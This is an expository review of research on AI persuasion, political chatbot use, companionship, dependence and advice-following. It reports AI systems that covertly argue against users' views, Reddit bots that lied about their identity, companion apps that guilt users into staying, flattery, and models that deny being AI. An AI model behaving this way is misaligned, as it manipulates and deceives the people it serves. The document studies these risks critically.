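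An experiment could help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the number of claims. Researchers could keep the number of claims the same, vary how many are true, and afterwards tell participants which were false. People who had weighed the claims should move back towards their original view, and they should move further if they had heard more false claims. If participants did not move back, it would be much harder to describe their change of mind as an exercise of agency.

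## Does AI persuasion carry over to everyday life?

AI has so far changed political views far less outside the laboratory than in it. AISI found that British people who researched political topics with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. In a field experiment by an outside researcher, a chatbot that secretly argued against its users' views for eight weeks barely changed them. People seldom choose to have a chatbot argue with them, which probably explains much of the gap. But even a tiny effect could matter if it reached everyone who uses a popular assistant.

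### How many voters asked a chatbot?

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Most of the team worked at AISI, and one co-author worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, one of the models the team later tested. Of the people who had used a chatbot in the previous four weeks, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

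The 13% is best read as an upper estimate. When the researchers asked the same people where they had found out about British politics, only 9% named chatbots, while 54% named television and 29% internet search. Some people may have asked a chatbot a single question and not counted it as a source. The survey option behind the 13% also covered any "UK current affairs or political issues", so someone who asked about a rail strike would count. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, describes this information as "directly relevant to their electoral choice", but the survey question didn't establish that.

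Of the people who asked chatbots about politics, 87% found the answers accurate and 62% thought them politically neutral. About 40% felt some influence on their voting intentions, and most of those said the chatbot had encouraged them to vote. These are people's own impressions from 2024, and far more people use chatbots now.

### Did chatbots leave people better informed?

To find out how this kind of research affects people's knowledge, Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,147 British residents. Participants first rated 16 statements, half true and half false, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, and the true ones came from reports by think tanks of differing politics. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Their ratings on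 the other two topics showed how much answers drifted without research.

A little over half the participants used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and the rest used a search engine. In the chatbot group, average agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. In the search group, the rise was 0.08 and the fall was 0.10. Both groups learned a little, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than the search users.

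The paper concludes that AI and search improved knowledge "to the same extent", but its data support a weaker claim. On the scale of its statistical model, research improved knowledge by 0.26, and chatbots differed from search by 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but this range extends past that threshold in both directions. The data therefore don't rule out an advantage for chatbots of up to half the whole learning effect, or a somewhat smaller advantage for search.

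A second trial, with 1,711 people, tested whether GPT-4o would do harm if it was instructed to take a side. Some participants used a version told to argue for a randomly chosen side, and others used a sycophantic version told to support whatever they already believed. Neither version changed people's belief in true or false statements more than ordinary GPT-4o did.

This seems to contradict the experiments in which the same model moved opinions by several points. Part of the explanation may be that the persuasive chatbot argued for one side with some people and the other side with others, so its effects could have cancelled out in the average. The task also differed, since participants were looking for facts and chose what to ask. That gave the chatbot fewer openings to argue.

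Everyday political use of chatbots looks more like this trial than like a debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages sent to chatbots. In 64.7% of them, people sought information or an explanation, and in most of the others they asked for help with writing or documents. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) directly compared persuasive and informational conversations. Models instructed to argue a side had a clear effect on people's views, whereas ordinary informational chats had no detectable effect. The estimate for informational chats was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

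Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that their trials covered only one country, four issues and short sessions. They did not test models known for a strong political slant or the newest chatbots of the time, which could search the web. Search engines have also started putting AI summaries above their results, so a search group today would be using AI too. The institute still calls fears about chatbots and elections "somewhat exaggerated", but warns that models are becoming more persuasive and need monitoring.

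### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

Twenty minutes with a chatbot that answers fairly is a mild test of AI persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a harsher and much longer one. Kalla had already seen large effects in his own work. He co-authored *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which found that leading models outperform standard campaign adverts in survey experiments.

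Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject naturally came up, without disclosing that it was doing so. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

In an invented example, the policy is a higher minimum wage. A supporter who asked the covert chatbot for a recipe would just get the recipe. If the same person asked for help with a café's staffing budget, the answer might dwell on how higher wages could lead to job losses.

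Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, which lets researchers compare effects across different scales. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, for example, the covert chatbot would have moved people by about 1 point and the open conversation by about 11. The open conversation would move someone in the middle of the range of opinion past about 14 of every 100 people, and the covert chatbot would move them past about one. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were equivalent to 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 for the covert chatbot.

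The covert effect may not be real. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of 0.034 between groups that small. The true effect could also be two or three times larger than measured, but that would still be well below the effect of the open conversation.

One reason eight weeks with the covert chatbot had less effect than one open conversation may be that many users hardly ever raised the policy. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment reveals the effect of being assigned to a conversation, which can differ from the effect of what people hear in it. Kalla's 0.034 is an average over everyone with the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If only one user in ten had raised it, that average would be consistent with an effect of 0.34 on those users, about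 as large as that of the open conversation.

The average over everyone is still the right figure for judging the danger of a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up, because the rarity of such moments helps limit the danger. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if a chatbot raised the subject itself. Timing also matters, because the open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use. Its effect was probably fresh when Kalla measured it, while some of the covert arguments would have been weeks old.

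Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument. His experiment supports this conclusion for covert persuasion about a policy people already had a view on.

### The case that the laboratory exaggerates

Simon accepts that AI can persuade people who are paying attention. But he argues that getting their attention is harder, and that political campaigns mostly compete for it.

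Cost estimates support his view. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, tries to convert experimental effects into effects in a real campaign. For the human side of the comparison, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's 16-point effect in a survey experiment would remain if a campaign ran it as an unskippable YouTube advert. According to Simon, the paper estimates that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but much smaller than one might expect from a technology that produces arguments for almost nothing, because campaigns still have to pay to find people who will listen.

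In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. He reports that when one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. So the chatbots had a long exchange with only two or three of every thousand people they contacted. Even these figures may be weak evidence about persuasion, since the campaigns in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) used the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

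Tadepalli's other electoral evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it. Republicans did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans. But election results have many causes, and the Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. The large experimental effects also came from conversations rather than adverts.

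Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. The report is from 2024, and investigators are more likely to find clumsy operations than skilful ones. Still, these operations failed to find an audience even though their operators had strong reasons to seek one.

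He describes persuasion in the laboratory as "easy mode". Participants volunteer, read long messages and start out trusting the source. They may also care less about the issue than someone who would refuse to discuss it. The effects also fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they contacted their participants again.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) judges today's AI to be more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch counts far more than argument as persuasion, including building relationships and attracting attention. It also rests on Linch's impression of AI's influence in the world, which Linch gives more weight than the experiments and which is hard for anyone else to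 check.

### What could make the effects larger?

Linch also gives reasons to think the experiments understate what AI can do. Research lags behind the models, and ethical rules prevent researchers from testing the most unscrupulous methods. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, the accounts changed minds often enough to rank in the 98th percentile of users. OpenAI had earlier placed the same model, GPT-4o, at around the 78th percentile by having contractors rate its written arguments. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, which OpenAI's test didn't include, and one posed as a trauma counsellor.

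The Reddit study is one of the few in which AI persuaded people who didn't know they were in an experiment. But those people had asked to hear opposing arguments, so the study doesn't show that AI can get people's attention in everyday life. Later models won't get that attention just by arguing better. They would need to become better at starting conversations people want to have, or at steering existing ones, and most persuasion studies so far begin once someone is already listening.

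The evidence on fading is also mixed. Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people who talked to a chatbot with stricter moral standards raised their average rating of how wrong an act was from 3.2 to 4.4, on a scale with a midpoint of 5. Two weeks later the average was 4.7. However, only 26 people were in that condition, and two weeks is a short time. Changes in beliefs about policy may also fade faster, because people keep hearing the other side.

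People may also be easier to persuade when they haven't made up their minds. Kalla's covert chatbot always argued against a view the person already held. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model substantially raised belief in the theory when told to promote it and substantially lowered belief when told to debunk it. Participants rated the promoting model as more informative and came away trusting AI more.

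People who are unsure about a claim are in nearly the same position as most voters facing a new tax or an unfamiliar candidate, who have no view yet. On such questions, a chatbot's first account might influence people more than weeks of arguing against a settled opinion. Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the effect, and that telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. Both remedies require someone to know that the model is misleading people, and in a covert campaign, the person who writes the model's instructions is very unlikely to add a rule about accuracy.

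People go to an assistant they trust of their own accord, so trust could solve the attention problem. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) describes a July 2026 trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom had up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back, though nobody had told it to push people towards saving. The conversations hardly changed people's understanding of inflation, but they did change how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending.

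The trial shows that AI can affect what people do without winning an argument, an effect that a study measuring only opinions would have missed. Because the researchers arranged these conversations, the trial doesn't show how many people would seek such advice. If millions of people consulted the same assistant, its tendency to recommend thrift could reduce spending across an economy. Human advisers also make mistakes, but their mistakes differ and so partly cancel out.

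The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends the argument to AI systems much more powerful than today's. Such systems might influence a person's friends, colleagues and most of what they read, and might be impossible to avoid. A trial that gives one person a slanted chatbot can't test this, because the people around them still hear from other sources. In Kalla's experiment, participants could read a normal newspaper or talk to someone with an unmodified assistant. The essay offers no measurements, and nothing like this has happened so far.

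### From one person to an electorate

Whether a small effect matters depends on how many people it reaches. A simple estimate multiplies three quantities:

*population effect = share exposed × effect per person × share that persists*

This illustrative example combines some figures from the studies with invented ones. In an electorate of 40 million, half the voters oppose a policy. In one scenario, a campaign's chatbot texts every opponent and openly argues for the policy. In the other, half of the opponents use an everyday assistant that covertly favours it.

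| | Campaign chatbot | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the electorate exposed | 0.125% | 25% |
| Effect per person exposed | 21 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Share that persists | 40% | 100% |
| Effect on the whole electorate | About 0.01 percentage points | 0.25 percentage points |
| Number of voters | 4,200 | 100,000 |

The exposed share for the campaign chatbot is based on the assumption that 0.25% of opponents have a long exchange with it, in line with the reply rates Tadepalli reports. The effects per person are those Kalla found for open and covert persuasion. The share of the effect that lasts, 40%, is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured after a month. The assistant keeps its full effect because people keep using it.

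The assistant changes about 24 times as many votes, though its effect on each person is much smaller. Everyone who uses the assistant has to count as exposed, not only those who discuss the policy with it, because Kalla's 1-point effect already accounts for how rarely the subject came up. Multiplying by the 13% of voters who asked chatbots about politics in 2024 would count that rarity twice.

A quarter of a percentage point would decide only a very close vote, and the estimate depends heavily on the true covert effect. The assistant changes no votes if that effect is zero, and 300,000 if it is three times larger. Rival assistants with opposite slants would partly cancel each other out, while the effects of assistants with the same slant would add up. People might also notice the slant and stop using the assistant, or a journalist might expose it.

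Researchers most need to measure how often people's ordinary conversations with AI assistants touch on questions where someone might want to influence their views. AISI's persuasion trials can't measure this, because the researchers choose the topic and assign people to discuss it. The companies that run the assistants could work it out from their own records.

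## What happens when people turn to AI for company and advice?

People who want company or advice start conversations with chatbots themselves, whereas a campaign has to find people who will listen to its chatbot. In a 2025 AISI survey, a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. AISI and Oxford researchers gave people a chatbot that behaved like a friend. Over four weeks, participants enjoyed it less but became sadder about parting from it, and their wellbeing did not improve. In another AISI trial, three-quarters of people reported following a chatbot's personal advice, but a few weeks later they were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. Other researchers have found benefits for some users, including from a chatbot that encouraged them to spend time with other people.

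### How many people use AI for company?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from a sample of 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary describes the 33% as "over a third", which is slightly too high.

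*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial that the same people then took part in. People who dislike chatbots were probably less likely to sign up for a month of talking to one, so the share of all adults who have used AI for company or support may be lower. Of the participants who had, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used apps designed for companionship. Rules that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of this use.

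The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports similar results from a later survey, which AISI helped to fund, of 2,000 British adults in December 2025. Among regular chatbot users, 31% said they used the technology for personal and emotional support. Of all those surveyed, 38% trusted chatbots for advice on personal relationships and 67% for information about health. Despite the title, the two surveys don't show that this use is increasing, because the 31% is a share of regular users, AISI's 33% is a share of all adults, and the questions differed.

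### What happened when a companion app went down

Surveys show how many people use AI for company, but not how much they would miss it. To study that, AISI looked at a Reddit forum with about 2.5 million members for users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. During one outage on 10 June, posting rose from an average of about 33 posts an hour to roughly 1,000, and the posts became much more negative. Many users described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some said they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities. Others asked fellow users for support.

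The surge is weak evidence of dependence. When any popular service fails, people go online to ask whether it has failed for everyone, so an outage of a bank's app or a video game might produce a similar jump. AISI reports no comparison with outages of other services. Even 1,000 posts would be only one for every 2,500 members, and people who were mildly annoyed or did something else had little reason to post.

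The content of the posts is more informative. It shows that some users experience the loss of a chatbot as something like withdrawal, and which symptoms researchers should ask about. But researchers can't tell from forum posts how common those symptoms are, whether a writer is exaggerating, or whether the writer was anxious before using the app. To find out, they would have to follow a known group of users through an outage.

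Posts can also cover a longer period than a single outage. Another team read 318 posts on the same forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In about a quarter, the writer seemed to be using the app for emotional or psychological support, according to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*. The researchers found accounts of conflict, withdrawal and relapse, which are recognised components of behavioural addiction. Relapse is particularly relevant to agency because the writer had decided to stop but didn't manage to. Teenagers who quit easily were probably less likely to post about it.

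### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

Forum users chose their app, so their distress might come from the app or from whatever led them to it. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding at random how friendly each person's chatbot would be.

They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose internal workings researchers can modify. When a language model processes text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces a reply. The researchers trained one more list of numbers, called a steering vector, on nearly 16,000 examples that each paired a friendly reply with a reserved one. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

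*steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector*

A positive value of the multiplier λ (lambda) makes friendly replies more likely, a negative value makes them less likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the relationship. At −1, it was cold and formal.

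The researchers could have given the model written instructions to be friendly, but participants might have talked it out of the role. In tests with simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of friendliness, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The vector also made the model more sycophantic at the friendlier settings, so some of the effects may have come from flattery.

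Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 91% of those stayed to the end. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy, and gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

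### Wanting it more while liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to bet long after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

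The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Friendly minus cold, in points | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with friendly chatbots |
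| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with friendly chatbots |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | No clear change |
| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

People gradually came to enjoy the friendly chatbots less and the cold ones more. Excitement normally fades in human relationships too, but people usually come to understand each other better. In this trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, yet they became sadder about stopping.

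It is less certain whether this amounts to craving. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people also feel sad at the end of a holiday without being addicted to it. The researchers paid participants to follow a fixed schedule, so they could not observe whether people would come back unasked, which is the most direct sign of craving.

The researchers included one test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could leave or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to their chatbot. 44% stayed. Their odds of staying were about twice those of people in another study who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. On average, people were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to friendly chatbots than to cold ones,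 partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

Kirk and colleagues looked at each person's trend separately and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependency. For 45%, wanting and liking rose together. Friendly chatbots produced about one more case of the first pattern for every 23 people than cold chatbots did. Friendly chatbots that also discussed personal matters, as a companion would, produced one more case for every 11 people than cold chatbots that discussed policy. The main analysis counted any rise or fall, however small, so these figures are not estimates of how many people became dependent.

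The talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* says that relationships with AI lead to self-reinforcing loops of attachment and distress, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. The paper found a correlation between sadness about parting and wanting AI company in future, but people might have felt sadder because they already wanted such company.

This attachment did not measurably improve people's wellbeing. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health, and people who used friendly chatbots scored no better than those who used cold ones. Friendly chatbots did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month.

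Unexpectedly, after a month, people who had discussed their feelings were in slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the group that had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. People who talked about their feelings may therefore have missed a small benefit they could have had from another kind of conversation, without becoming worse off than before. Talking about feelings also greatly increased their reliance on the chatbot, by 8.6 points, though the questions used to measure reliance were about discussing problems and acting on advice, which apply much more naturally to personal troubles than to policy debates.

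### Why did moderate friendliness produce the strongest attachment?

People's attachment, enjoyment and wish for AI company in future all peaked at a friendliness setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. If friendliness worked like a drug, we would expect the higher setting to create more dependence.

Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. A chatbot that remembers to ask about your day seems pleasant. If it claims to have had a difficult childhood, or declares deep affection after ten minutes, it reminds you that it is a machine pretending to be something else. People then like it less and form a weaker bond. Less coherent replies are unlikely to explain the result, because 297 people in an earlier test did not find the replies at the strongest setting noticeably less coherent.

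The researchers did not test the uncanny valley explanation directly. People might also react badly to a person who became intimate so quickly, in which case the problem is the pace of the relationship rather than the other party being a machine. Slowly increasing the chatbot's friendliness over several months would help separate these explanations. If pace is the problem, a chatbot that moved gradually from 0.5 to 1 might create more attachment than either setting did in the trial.

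Commercial chatbots are close to this peak. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become friendlier by nearly one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.3. Companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where friendliness is most appealing, so they could unintentionally reach the level that creates the most attachment. If the trend has continued, many current models may already be at that level.

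### Who benefits from AI companionship?

AISI's trial measured average effects in the general population, using a model not designed for therapy. Other studies have found benefits, at least in the short term. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), which AISI's Christopher Summerfield co-wrote, people felt better after talking to a chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, partly because users felt heard.

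Lasting benefits are harder to find. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. The app had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that, four weeks later, the word games had become more of a habit than the app, so a companion app isn't necessarily addictive for an average person who tries one.

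The more encouraging long-term results come from chatbots with a specific purpose. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at several institutions used a wellbeing app called Flourish for six weeks, and their resilience increased compared with a control group's. The researchers suspect the app helped partly because it got students to do things with other people, such as expressing gratitude, which also made them feel closer to their campus community. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, likewise finds stronger evidence for therapeutic chatbots than for companions. It also concludes that researchers have documented dependency in some groups of users but have not measured how much of it AI causes across a population.

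The people who could gain most from AI companionship may also be most at risk from it. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that Character.AI users with few friends offline felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. But they may have sought support because they were already becoming lonelier, which is hard to rule out unless researchers randomly assign people to seek it.

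In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

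Of these people, 84% used AI most often for productivity, although most had also used it socially at some point. Some said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet is a small social contact, and an assistant that fixes it removes the reason to ask. The effect on loneliness was small, however. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected a break from technology to help.

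### Do people follow a chatbot's advice?

The other AISI trial tested whether a single conversation could change what people did next. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults in July 2025 for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. Most then discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while the control group talked to it about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants reported what they had done two to three weeks later.

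Among participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice. The control group discussed hobbies, and the chatbot made suggestions there too, such as a new game to try, which 59.5% reported following. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the share by about 16 percentage points. Giving the model participants' personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

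People followed advice on serious matters too. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had acted on it. A language model rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each main suggestion was, and people followed high-stakes suggestions about as often as trivial ones. These figures are all self-reported. Someone who promised to exercise daily and went for one walk could honestly say they had followed the advice, and others may have said so to please the researchers.

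People who discussed a problem ended up no better off than those who discussed a hobby. Their wellbeing was slightly lower immediately after the conversation, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about something unpleasant, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was equally true in the control group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better later.

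The advice may still have been useful despite this result. The trial had no group that went without a conversation, and the wellbeing score combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms and social life. Someone could find a tip about a job application useful without sleeping any better three weeks later. The advice may also have been good by other standards. In the 2025 paper *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI advice with the most popular Reddit replies to the same kinds of questions, and ranked the AI's higher for effectiveness and warmth.

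Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this by counting participants whose answers moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, or whose symptoms clearly worsened. About 6% to 8% met these criteria, whichever conversation they had been assigned. But one short session with a filtered chatbot is very different from the weeks of intense use by distressed people that lawsuits against AI companies describe.

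### Advice, craving and self-direction

Someone who asks for advice, thinks about it and acts on it is exercising agency, whether the adviser is a doctor, a friend or a machine. A high rate of following advice therefore does not by itself show that people have lost agency. Participants in the AISI trial chose their own problems and were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests the chatbot sometimes gave them an option they had not considered.

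It would be more worrying if people followed good and bad advice equally often. AISI's trial can't show whether they do, because the researchers filtered out advice that might be harmful. Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose, but high-stakes advice can also be sound, such as seeing a doctor about a persistent symptom. There is some evidence that people weigh the reasons they hear. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. But in an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them during the conversation.

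When people want a chatbot more but enjoy it less, and get no measurable benefit from it, their use is harder to describe as a free choice. People direct their own lives partly by noticing what is good for them and doing more of it. If their urge to return grows while their reasons for returning weaken, their behaviour no longer follows their own judgement. Kirk and colleagues found an early, mild form of this pattern in people who had not chosen their chatbot and could stop at any time. The differences were mostly a few points on a 100-point scale.

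Companies can strengthen the urge deliberately. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics made people stay longer. A user who stays after meaning to log off has lost a little control over their time and, unlike the participants in AISI's trial, is dealing with a company that profits from their attention.

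Some evidence also bears directly on people's sense of their own agency. Zhao and colleagues found that, two weeks after the break from AI ended, people who had given it up for longer felt more autonomous and more competent than the others, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. This difference was not present at the end of the break, however, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey. The result for autonomy was also only just distinguishable from chance. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a separate survey of companion users, in which more attached users reported greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of who they were. That survey can't show whether the attachment came first.

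Advice could affect collective agency even if each person follows it freely. A human adviser influences a few dozen people, while a popular chatbot gives advice to millions. A user who sees only their own conversation could not detect a bias like the one in AISI's 2024 test of career advice.

### Safeguards

Because people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose, Luettgau and colleagues argue that developers should build in protection rather than rely on users' discretion. They tested one such protection, a small model that checked every chatbot message before the participant saw it. They trained it on thousands of examples of advice that medical professionals, career coaches and relationship counsellors had rated for harm. When it flagged a message as potentially harmful, the chatbot wrote another. After reviewing the flagged messages by hand, the researchers concluded that 0.09%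 of all messages were potentially harmful, and that 22 people would have received at least one without the check.

Telling the chatbot to put safety first did not detectably change how often it gave harmful advice, so the separate checker was the more useful protection. However, the checker's quality was limited by the expert ratings it learned from. The experts often disagreed, and the researchers had to discard some of the examples and some experts' ratings.

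Attachment is harder to prevent, because no single message causes it. Stopping chatbots from remembering their users may do little to help. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to attachment, although it did make people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. In a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that closeness depended more on repeated conversations than on whether the model had information about the person.

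Changing the chatbot's manner looks more promising. Kirk and colleagues see reason for optimism because users gradually came to like the less friendly versions and found them just as helpful. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would give them more control, but on the first day they would probably pick the friendly version, whose appeal fades. Akbulut and colleagues made a narrower change. They noticed in a pilot that their model sometimes made conversations more emotional than necessary, so they instructed it not to.

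Other proposals address the distress people feel when a companion disappears. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, recommends that companies warn users before changing a model, phase out old versions gradually and let people keep a copy of their conversations. It also proposes that companions help users practise social skills to use with friends and family, much as Flourish encourages students to contact other people. The recommendations rest mainly on public Reddit posts, and this evidence has the same limits as the Reddit posts in AISI's outage study.

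The AI Security Institute says its Human Influence team both measures these risks and develops ways to reduce them. The methods of its friendship trial would work well for testing those interventions. Researchers could randomly assign users either an ordinary companion or one that suggests ending a conversation or calling a friend, then stop paying them and see who keeps using it.

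## Can people tell when an AI is deceiving or flattering them?

People often can't tell. They are poor at catching lies, and AISI found that AI was better than people at getting strangers to give away secrets, but it has described that result only in a talk, without figures for how often either side caught the other lying. Its two studies from 2026 mainly tested models rather than people. When users asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, some models disclosed it 92% of the time and others only 8%. Models flattered users more when they stated an opinion than when they asked a question.

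### Lying in a guessing game

The guessing game in AISI's 2025 agenda resembles one that Alan Turing made famous. As *Who are you?* (2026) describes Turing's version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a woman and a man pretending to be her. In AISI's version, the detective questions a single target, who may be lying about their gender. People and chatbots both play as detective and as target.

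Putting people and chatbots in the same role lets researchers compare them. In an invented example, human detectives guess right 65% of the time when a person lies to them, but only 50% of the time when a chatbot does, which is no better than chance. The chatbot is therefore the better liar. Comparing human and chatbot detectives in the same way would show which are better at catching lies.

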